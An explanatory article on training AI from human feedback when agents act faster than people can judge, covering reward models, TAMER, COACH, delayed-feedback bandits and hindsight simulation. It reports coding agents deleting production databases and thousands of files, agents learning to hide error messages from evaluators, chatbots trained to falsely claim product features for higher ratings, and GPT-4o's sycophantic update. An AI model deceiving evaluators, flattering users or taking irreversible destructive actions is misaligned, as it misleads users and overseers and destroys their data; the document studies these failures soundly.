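# Training AI from human judgement when its actions take effect faster than people can assess them

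## How AI learns from human judgement, and four ways the judgement can be too slow

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. There is no formula for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip, for example, but most people can compare two attempts and pick the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from TAMER, an early system in which people scored a learning program's actions one by one, to ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 made the method famous. RLHF is now one of several training stages. In another, developers train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises, so no person has to judge the results.

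Training an AI system from human judgement depends on an evaluator, the person (or the model standing in for a person) who judges what the system did. An evaluator reading a chatbot's answer during training can take as long as they like, because the answer has no effect in the meantime. But when an AI agent runs commands on a computer, they take effect as it runs them, often in less time than a person needs to read them. Whether human judgement can still train such a system depends a good deal on which of several delays is causing the problem.

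### From comparisons to a trained policy

A policy is a system's rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and a trajectory is a recorded sequence of situations and actions. RLHF starts by letting a policy act, even if it acts badly, and saving the trajectories.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of an AI controlling simulated robots or playing Atari games. People could mark one clip as better, call the two equal, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

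The next step is to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour and puts out a number. No person supplies the numbers. Developers adjust the network until its scores predict which of two pieces people prefer, and the usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two pieces of behaviour, the probability that the evaluator prefers A is

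$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the evaluator picks A is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 0.73. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, while a gap of 3 gives 0.95. (Differences in Elo rating predict the results of chess games in much the same way.) For each comparison, the fitting procedure penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so the choices that the network predicted worst change its scores most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, since people make some errors even when the difference is obvious, and this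 lowers the 0.95 to 0.91.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy acts, the reward model scores its actions, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour with higher scores. Because the reward model runs at machine speed, people need to judge very little of the behaviour themselves. In the 2017 experiments, they judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed almost as well as when they were trained on the true score. One robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

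The steps ran at the same time, and people kept making new comparisons throughout. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the policy later behaved in ways that the early clips did not cover. In the game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

With language models, people compare answers instead of clips. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers, then have people compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, they train the language model against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. The reward model is only an approximation, and without the penalty, optimising hard against it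 can produce bad answers that score well. The paper proposes direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. This makes training much simpler, but people still have to compare the answers, which takes just as long.

In the language-model version, one verdict covers a whole response, however long. Lambert notes that the response also does not normally determine the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. An agent working on a computer, by contrast, takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation in which it takes the next.

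### Three durations

The consequence delay is the time between an action and the effect that matters. The judgement time is the time an evaluator needs to reach a sound verdict on an action once they have the evidence. The correction time is the time between a bad action and somebody undoing it or retraining the policy.

The delay between an action and its consequences varies widely. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come too late for people to judge the task unaided. At the other extreme, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent working through the code editor Cursor took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The deletion took a single call to the cloud provider, according to the founder's account in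 Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

People need some minimum time to judge a piece of behaviour, however short the piece is. Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while to work out what was happening in very short clips, and that judgement time grew roughly in line with clip length only for longer clips. They chose the shortest clips for which that held. A single command from an agent's log is like a very short clip. A command to delete a folder takes a second to read, but the evaluator may then need several minutes to find out what was in the folder and who was using it.

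Correction involves two separate jobs, repairing the damage and retraining the policy, and each has its own timescale. Cursor, the company behind the editor, says that most providers of language models release a new one only every few months. Cursor trains its own coding model on users' reactions and can ship an improved version as often as every five hours, according to Daily Dose of Data Science's summary of a post from March 2026. Even five hours is 2,000 times as long as the nine seconds at PocketOS.

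### Four failures of one file-managing agent

An invented example shows how these durations combine. A company lets an agent manage the files on a live server, and the disk is nearly full. The agent goes to work:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent lists the folders by size. |
| 3 s | It moves a folder of invoice templates to another disk. |
| 6 s | It compresses last year's logs. |
| 9 s | It deletes a folder named "export_tmp", which holds contracts that customers have uploaded. |
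| 10 s | The contracts are gone. |
| 12 s | It reports 40 gigabytes freed and no errors, then starts the next job. |
| 3,600 s | The hourly billing program cannot find the invoice templates and stops. |

The agent keeps taking one action every three seconds, day and night. An evaluator needs 120 seconds to judge one action reliably, and spends most of that time checking which programs and people use the files. Restoring a folder from last night's backup takes 7,200 seconds.

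**It can be unclear which action is being judged.** Someone watching the log sees the deletion and presses a button marked "bad". Reading and reacting take four seconds, so the press comes at 13 seconds, one second after the agent has filed its report. If the training program attaches each press to the most recent action, it penalises the report instead of the deletion. The billing failure is harder to trace because the complaint arrives after about 1,200 actions, and neither the person complaining nor the training program has any obvious reason to connect it with a move at 3 seconds. Working out which earlier action a reward or judgement refers to is called credit assignment. According to Leike and colleagues, one advantage of reward models is that the user need only judge outcomes and can leave credit assignment to the learning algorithm. But the algorithm still needs a record that links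 the judgement to the right stretch of behaviour, and a bare "bad" at 3,600 seconds does not supply one.

**The verdict comes before the outcome is visible.** Now suppose the evaluator knows which action to judge. They spend the full 120 seconds checking the move of the invoice templates, find the files intact on the other disk and, at 123 seconds, mark the action as good. The billing program stops nearly an hour later, by which time the approval may already be in the training data. Faster evaluators would not help, because someone who judged instantly would only approve the move two minutes sooner.

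Errors of this kind may not cancel out over many verdicts. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happened. They proved that, under their assumptions, training favours the policies whose behaviour looks best to the evaluator, even if other policies do better. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide its error messages. An evaluator who sees a clean screen cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or hid a failed installation. If the evaluator tends to assume that nothing failed, the agent learns to hide errors. Evaluators also cannot see effects that have not happened yet, so the file agent's "no errors" at 12 seconds can lead to the same mistake, even though the agent has hidden nothing.

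**The harm is done before a verdict can stop or undo it.** The deletion at 9 seconds has a consequence delay of one second. An evaluator who starts on it at once reaches a verdict at 129 seconds, too late to save the contracts even if the verdict is correct and attached to the right action. After that, the lasting harm depends on the correction time and on what can be recovered. The backup restores most of the files after two hours, but whatever customers uploaded since last night is lost. If the lost files had been unimportant, a late verdict would have been enough, because it could still improve the next version of the policy. This is why some researchers treat low-stakes settings, where no small number of decisions can do great harm before correction, as a separate and easier problem.

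In September 2026 a developer reported a case close to the invented one. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the developer said that Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or about 470 files a second. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that while rebuilding a test environment, the agent found links to folders elsewhere on the machine, treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. The incident also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery, so the developer could not use it to undo the deletion. At the average rate, the agent would have deleted about 28,000 files by the time a person watching from the start had taken a minute to understand the problem.

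**There are more actions than people can judge.** At one action every three seconds, the agent takes 28,800 actions a day. Judging them all at 120 seconds each would take 960 hours, or 120 people working eight-hour shifts, even if every effect were immediate, visible and easy to reverse. Some real systems are far busier. The model that suggests code as people type in Cursor's editor handles over 400 million requests a day. Reviewing them all at three seconds each, the fast end of the contractors' range in 2017, would take about 333,000 hours a day. Cursor instead trains the model on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. This provides many verdicts, but users may only glance at a suggestion before accepting or rejecting it.

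The standard approach is to have people judge a sample of actions and rely on the reward model for the rest. This works well for common behaviour, as the backflips show, but less well for rare mistakes. If the file agent deletes something vital once in 10,000 actions, it will make nearly three such deletions a day. A single evaluator who judges 240 randomly chosen actions per shift will find one about every six weeks.

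### Judging in training and judging live

All of these timings are for an agent working on a real server. Much of the difficulty goes away if the evaluator reviews a recording instead. The evaluator can then spend an afternoon on the file agent's twelve-second job, stopping at each command, looking up who owns "export_tmp", and attaching the verdict to the deletion itself. If the developers ran the job on a copy of the server, the real contracts were safe, and the evaluator can let the copy run for another hour to see whether billing still works. Leike and colleagues make the same point about research in simulation, where the worst outcome is having to restart the program. On real tasks, they write, some outcomes are so harmful that the agent has to avoid them altogether.

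If the recording ends at 12 seconds, or the copied server has no billing program, evaluators can't see the outcome however long they look. Slow replay improves each verdict but usually takes more of an evaluator's time, so the same number of evaluators can judge a smaller share of the actions.

An evaluator judging live must reach a verdict before the command runs to prevent the deletion, which means either deciding in a second or two or making the agent wait. Waiting can take much longer than the work itself. The median turn in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering. If the file agent worked in turns of that length, it would take about 15 actions in each, and an evaluator who needed 120 seconds per action would still be on the first when the turn ended. Checking all 15 before they ran would turn 45 seconds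 of work into more than half an hour.

Some models are trained on feedback from live use. Cursor reports that its coding model, Composer, receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and expects feedback to come every few hours or less often as agents take on longer tasks. The company thinks the later feedback will be better because users will be judging finished work instead of single edits. An hour's delay is harmless for training the next version, but the feedback comes soon enough to correct the edit itself only if nothing irreversible has happened within that hour. A file agent retrained on Cursor's fastest schedule would take 6,000 actions under its old policy before each update.

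Slow judgement during training is ordinarily enough for fast action later. Nobody judged the backflipping robot's movements as it made them, because the policy had learned enough from earlier judgements to act without new ones. But Leike and colleagues describe feedback on what an agent has done as "only reactive". To prevent an unacceptable outcome the first time it becomes possible, the reward model has to be right about situations that the agent has never been in. If evaluators spent months carefully reviewing recorded deletions on copied servers, the file agent might then leave every folder of contracts alone, even at full speed with nobody watching. But it might also meet a link that looks like a folder, which none of the recordings contained. No judgement from training covers that case directly, and at 470 files a second there is no time to ask for a new one.

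## Matching a late judgement to the action it was about

When an evaluator judges a moving agent by pressing keys, each press may arrive several actions late. Researchers have studied the problem of matching presses to actions, called credit assignment, mostly with games and small robots, where the lag is often under a second and the evaluator can see what each action does.

### How TAMER divides the credit for a key press

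*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent does not receive the game's score. Instead, it learns a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts how much reinforcement the trainer would give for action *a* in situation *s*. In each situation, it takes the available action with the highest predicted reinforcement. If the trainer keeps punishing that action, its predicted value eventually drops below another's, and the agent tries the other action.

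After each press, the program compares the trainer's reinforcement with the model's prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It leaves the model unchanged when there is no press, because a silent trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching.

If the agent acts only every few seconds, the program can simply attach each press to the latest action. At several actions per second, trainers cannot label them individually. For fast tasks, Knox and Stone therefore treat the target of a press as uncertain. They choose a probability density *f*(*x*) for the delay *x* between an event and the trainer's response to it. If a time step began *tᵢ* seconds before the press and ended *tᵢ₋₁* seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step:

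$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The credits for all the steps add up to one. The density of reaction times is zero below 0.2 seconds because people cannot react faster than that, so anything the agent did in the 0.2 seconds before a judgement gets neither credit nor blame.

One of the two test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car took an action about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density is then 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second, inside that window and zero outside it. For a press that comes just as a step ends, the credits are:

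| Time step | Time before the press | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The program then averages the descriptions of these steps, weighted by credit, and corrects the model's prediction for the average. If the car was accelerating right until the latest step and then switched to the left, a "bad" press counts only against accelerating right. The method assumes that the trainer had a single step in mind, so the other steps in the window wrongly get some of the credit. Knox and Stone expected the harm from this to be small, because the credit is spread over recent events anyway.

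### What people could train with it

The other task was Tetris. Each placement of a piece counted as one action, and the agent made less than one placement per second, so the program did not need to spread the credit for feedback over several actions. Nine people trained agents, and the researchers counted only each person's third run. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. An earlier learning program had cleared about 5 lines by its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually played far better than any of the human-trained agents. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned almost nothing in the first 500. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

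Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents in three runs of twenty attempts each, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared the agents with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the time the car took to reach the goal. They tuned one version of Sarsa for total performance over three attempts and another for total performance over twenty. The human-trained agents beat the three-attempt version throughout and the twenty-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which they were about level with the latter. The agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the twenty-attempt version. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the rest.

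So people without technical training can teach an agent that acts faster than they can respond. It is less clear how much the credit formula contributed to this, since Knox and Stone did not also run Mountain Car with every press attached to the latest action.

### Whether one press can stand for the long run

TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted immediate reinforcement and ignores any reinforcement that may follow, a feature it shares with approval feedback. This makes sense only if the trainer has already considered the later effects. A good Mountain Car trainer, for instance, rewards the car for backing away from the goal when it needs a run-up. The TAMER project page at UT Austin describes such feedback as "a complete judgement on the long-term desirability of recent behavior". TAMER therefore relies on foresight feedback, which is judgement based on the trainer's prediction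 of what will happen.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tested what happens if an agent adds up future reward as well. They varied the discount factor γ, which sets how much later reward counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as immediate reward). They first trained new agents on the 19 reward models from the Mountain Car experiment. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance: the car never reached the goal in the 400 steps allowed. With γ at 0.99, 18 models led to the same result.

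This happened because trainers were generous with praise. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive reward than negative, even when their agents played badly. An agent that adds up future praise can then do best by going round in circles, because reaching the goal ends the attempt and stops the praise. Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits". With γ at 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step has a long-run value of 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50, which may be higher than the value of any path to the goal.

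The Mountain Car trainers had been teaching short-sighted agents and may have adapted to them. In a further experiment, people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze, and the researchers varied γ during the training itself. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a positive circuit.

The researchers then changed the task so that the robot returned to the start after reaching the water and continued to receive reward. The agents with γ at 0.99 did about as well as the short-sighted ones and learned more about the goal. Of the 19 that learned the task at this setting, 18 found the water from all ten unfamiliar starting cells, and 9 found another way when the researchers blocked the best route. No agent with γ below 0.9 got around the block. People's presses evidently carried information about both single moves and where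 the robot should end up, and a short-sighted agent makes little use of the latter.

These results support short-sighted learning for tasks that end at a goal, but they are weaker evidence that people can judge long-term effects in general. The trainers knew the goal and could see the whole maze. Someone watching the file agent move the invoice templates would need to know about a billing program that isn't shown on the screen. In 2009 Knox and Stone left open how TAMER would need to change for tasks where the behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late.

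### When the same action earns praise and then blame

Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), using a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them two rounds of matching behaviour. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the first step of the detour 9.8 on average after watching a bad dog, −18.3 after an alright dog and −10.8 after a good one.

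A model like TAMER's, which stores one value for each action in each situation, cannot represent this. The researchers' alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here *Q* is the expected long-run reward if the agent takes action *a* and then follows its current policy π, and *V* is the expected long-run reward if it follows π from the start. The advantage of a good action is large while the agent rarely takes it, and shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it. COACH has no reward model, and each press directly makes the action more or less likely, so trainers can praise less and less without the agent forgetting what it has learned.

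TAMER did forget in the researchers' robot tests. They used many rapid rewards to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever a ball was in view, and they taught it to drive forward when only a cylinder was in view. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. That single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted value of staying below that of moving.

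The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH applied each press to the action six steps earlier, a fixed delay of 0.198 seconds. It also applied the press to the actions before that one, with less strength the older they were. For an ordinary press, the strength fell by 5% per step, halving about every 0.45 seconds. For a special press worth four times as much, it fell by only 0.01% per step, so the press still affected actions from minutes earlier. The trainer used this special press to reward a whole sequence at once. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then gave one large reward. From then on, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

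The robot learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each with COACH, but with TAMER it learned only the three simple ones and failed at the two that combined several skills. One of the researchers did all the training, so these tests show what a skilled trainer can do rather than what most people would achieve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

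### Wider windows and live corrections

TAMER's original model was too simple to learn from raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network in *Deep TAMER* and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. They also widened the window, assuming that a key press could refer to any action from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. At about 20 actions per second, that window covers about 76 actions. One press therefore gives very little information about any single action, so the program stored every press with the actions in its window and kept retraining on them. It updated the network from this store every 10 steps, while people pressed a key about once every 25 steps.

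Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. All the agents ended up at least as good as their trainers, and six were better. Two leading reinforcement learning methods of the time learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and in earlier tests they had still failed after at least 50 million steps. The original TAMER failed too, probably because its linear model could not handle images.

The width of the window matters for the file agent, where the "bad" press came four seconds after the deletion and one second after the report. The Mountain Car window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds would assign all the blame to the report, while the Deep TAMER window would assign 79% to the deletion and 21% to the report. A wider window does not help with the billing complaint, because a window of an hour would cover 1,200 actions and assign less than 0.1% of the blame to the one that moved the templates.

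Another approach is to make the delay more regular. In *GUIDE* (2024), trainers give feedback continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale instead of occasionally pressing keys. *GUIDE* argues that this makes it reasonable to assume a constant delay, and uses the same value in all its studies.

A person can also correct a robot live by taking over the controls. This is more informative than a key press because it shows the robot what to do instead, but it still comes late. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay of human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which their robot would take 6 to 24 actions. If the training program treated everything before the takeover as good behaviour, the robot would learn the mistake along with the correction. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) concerns learning from late corrections, and cites COACH and a survey of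 time delays in remote-controlled robots.

### Judging recordings instead

When evaluators compare recorded clips, there is no reaction lag to correct for, because each judgement applies to a known stretch of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had a further reason to use recordings, since an agent trained with COACH learns only while someone is giving feedback, and Atari games can take thousands of hours of practice.

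When people judge clips, the software has to solve two credit assignment problems. The first is to work out which moments in a clip led to the person's judgement. The reward model scores each time step separately and predicts the preference from the sum of the scores across the clip, which lasts 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, in the Atari games. If people keep preferring clips in which an enemy ship explodes, the model can learn to give those moments high scores. The second problem is to connect these moments with actions taken before the clip began. The reinforcement learning algorithm does this by counting later rewards when it evaluates an action.

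In TAMER, the trainer has to consider an action's long-term effects, but Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. Their method also avoids the conditions that led to positive circuits. A clip can win only if another loses, so generous evaluators cannot add to the total, and the researchers removed the signals that end an attempt.

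But the algorithm gives little weight to rewards that come long after an action. In the Atari games it used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, at 15 steps per second, so a reward ten seconds after an action counts for 22% of its value, and a reward a minute later for about 0.01%. At that setting the algorithm would not connect a billing failure with a move an hour earlier, even if someone had judged a clip of the failure.

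The length of the clips also matters. The researchers tried single frames in the robot tasks and found they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same result. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. In the game Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. The clip method also requires much more practice by the agent. Warnell and colleagues point out that it ran about 10 million steps in a simulator during training, while Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps and no simulator, which matters for a physical robot.

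### What delay costs in theory

Mathematicians use multi-armed bandits to study how much late feedback harms learning. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses one of *K* options and sees a reward only for the option it chose. Regret is how much less total reward the learner can expect than it would get by always choosing the best option. A bound on regret limits how large it can get over *T* rounds.

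Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied a learner in roughly the position of someone reading customer complaints. After each round, it sees only the sum of the rewards that happen to arrive, with no record of which choices earned them. If each option's average reward stays the same, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

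where 𝔼[τ] is the average delay. This requires that the learner knows the average delay and an upper limit on it, and that the limit is not too large compared with *T*. The part due to delay does not grow with the number of rounds, and the missing labels add essentially nothing to it.

Missing labels matter more if the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round (the adversarial case). For delays of up to *d* rounds, *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) gives a best possible regret of about √((*d* + *K*)*T*) with labels and √((*d* + 1)*KT*) without them. In the paper's unlabelled version, the effect of one choice can also be spread over several rounds.

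Suppose there are 10 options, a million rounds and a constant delay of 100 rounds. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give these rough sizes for the regret:

| Rewards | No delay | Delayed, with labels | Delayed, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable averages | 3,200 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Adversarial | 3,200 | 10,500 | 31,800 |

*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) improves the labelled results. In the stable case, its algorithm divides the delay term by the number of options, so the extra 1,000 in the example falls to 100 or less. The algorithm also comes close to the best possible regret in the adversarial case, and it does not need the case specified in advance.

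Some results cover comparisons like those in RLHF. In *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2024), delay multiplies the bound by a constant instead of adding to it. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons that arrive after a random delay. It assumes the learner is given the probability that a verdict arrives within a given number of rounds.

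The learners without labels do well because they can repeat an action. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' algorithm keeps choosing one option for at least 2*d* + 1 rounds, or 201 in the example, until everything it observes comes from that option. An advertiser can test an advert this way, but a file agent should not delete 201 folders to find out whether anyone needed them. These models also assume that no single choice causes a loss of more than one unit, so an agent's regret could be low by their measure even if one of its actions destroyed a company's only copy of its records.

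## Judging before the outcome is known, and judging after it

A verdict can refer to the right action and still be wrong. For example, the evaluator approved moving the invoice templates, and billing failed nearly an hour later. This approval was foresight feedback, which relies on the evaluator's prediction of the outcome. If they had waited the hour or watched a simulation of it, they could have given hindsight feedback, which comes after the real or simulated outcome.

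Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that foresight feedback does more damage than ordinary human error would, because an AI system's output can influence the evaluator's prediction of the outcome. Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

### Two estimates of what advice is worth

Liang and colleagues consider a person who talks to an AI system and then acts on what they heard. The person's utility is the sum of the rewards they receive while acting, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Nobody knows this sum when the conversation ends, so a rating at that point can only reflect an estimate. The paper defines two:

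$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[\,U(s,z)\,] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[\,U(s,z)\,]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, *z* is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and *U*(*s*, *z*) is the utility they can expect from that starting point. The foresight value averages over *b*, the person's own beliefs about the world. The hindsight value averages over *w*, the predictions of a world model, which is a program that simulates what happens next.

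The state of mind *z* appears in both formulas because it affects what the person does. For example, a customer who has just heard a glowing description of a television is more likely to buy it. The description also raises the foresight value of the purchase, because *b* depends on the conversation. It does not change *w*, provided that the world model never sees the conversation.

### How early ratings can reward false hopes

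If the value of advice lies mostly in what happens after someone follows it, a person who rates the advice before then has to predict the result, partly from what the system told them. The system can therefore earn higher ratings by giving better advice or by making people more hopeful about the same advice. Training makes highly rated behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the rating, so if raising hopes is easier, training will favour it, even though nobody asked for exaggeration.

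The strength of the effect depends on how much evaluators can find out for themselves. Someone who can look up a television's specifications has less need to trust the description. The effect should be strongest when the system knows much more than the evaluator and the evaluator has no quick way to check.

An invented example shows why a simulator can help even if it makes mistakes. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A suitable purchase counts as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. If the chatbot admits that nothing fits, the customer buys nothing. If it falsely claims that one set has 8K, the customer is 95% sure that the set is suitable and buys it, expecting a value of 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. If a simulator judges suitability correctly in 80% of cases, the average simulated result after the false claim is 0.20 − 0.80, or −0.60, which is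 lower than the 0 for admitting that nothing fits.

| When the customer rates the chatbot | Honest answer | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before any outcome | 0 | 0.90 |
| After an outcome from the 80% simulator | 0 | −0.60 |
| After an outcome from a simulator that trusts the chatbot's claim | 0 | 0.90 |
| After the real outcome | 0 | −1 |

Training rewards honesty with any simulator that is right more than half the time, as long as its errors are unrelated to what the chatbot said. If the simulator takes the chatbot's claim as true, training can reward dishonesty again. This is why Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

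### Tests on shoppers, diners and students

The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case the user chose one of three options, each with a price and eight features, or none. The chatbot could see the full list of features, some of which were marked "not specified", but the user had to ask the chatbot about them.

Choosing nothing gave a utility of 0, and choosing an option that failed the user's requirement gave −1. For a suitable option, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,000 scored 0.67.

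A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users. It talked to the chatbot, made a choice and compared the service with that of another conversation. With immediate feedback, it did this straight after choosing. With hindsight feedback, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train two small models. The shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, were:

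| Training algorithm | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains against a reward model, received almost perfect ratings. Yet at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable, since no other outcome scores below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it.

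Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement for a product, asked one of the two chatbots about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

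| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots. People's first ratings correlated with their true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other. The other chatbot's users therefore could not tell good advice from bad when they first rated it.

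The training also affected performance on tasks other than shopping. On the hallucination tasks in TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before the training, 0.43 after training on immediate shopping feedback, and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

The people in the study were not spending their own money, and a language model produced the ratings used for training. The setting also suited the argument unusually well, because the chatbot was the only source of information about the features. Still, the study is good evidence that immediate ratings can teach a model to mislead, and that fairly crude information about outcomes can prevent it.

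### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a public release. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. People usually press these buttons before acting on the reply, so the new signal was largely foresight feedback. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

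The checks before release had the same weakness. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but a trial that measures how much people like the replies is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to please them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, though, and released the model because of the positive trial.

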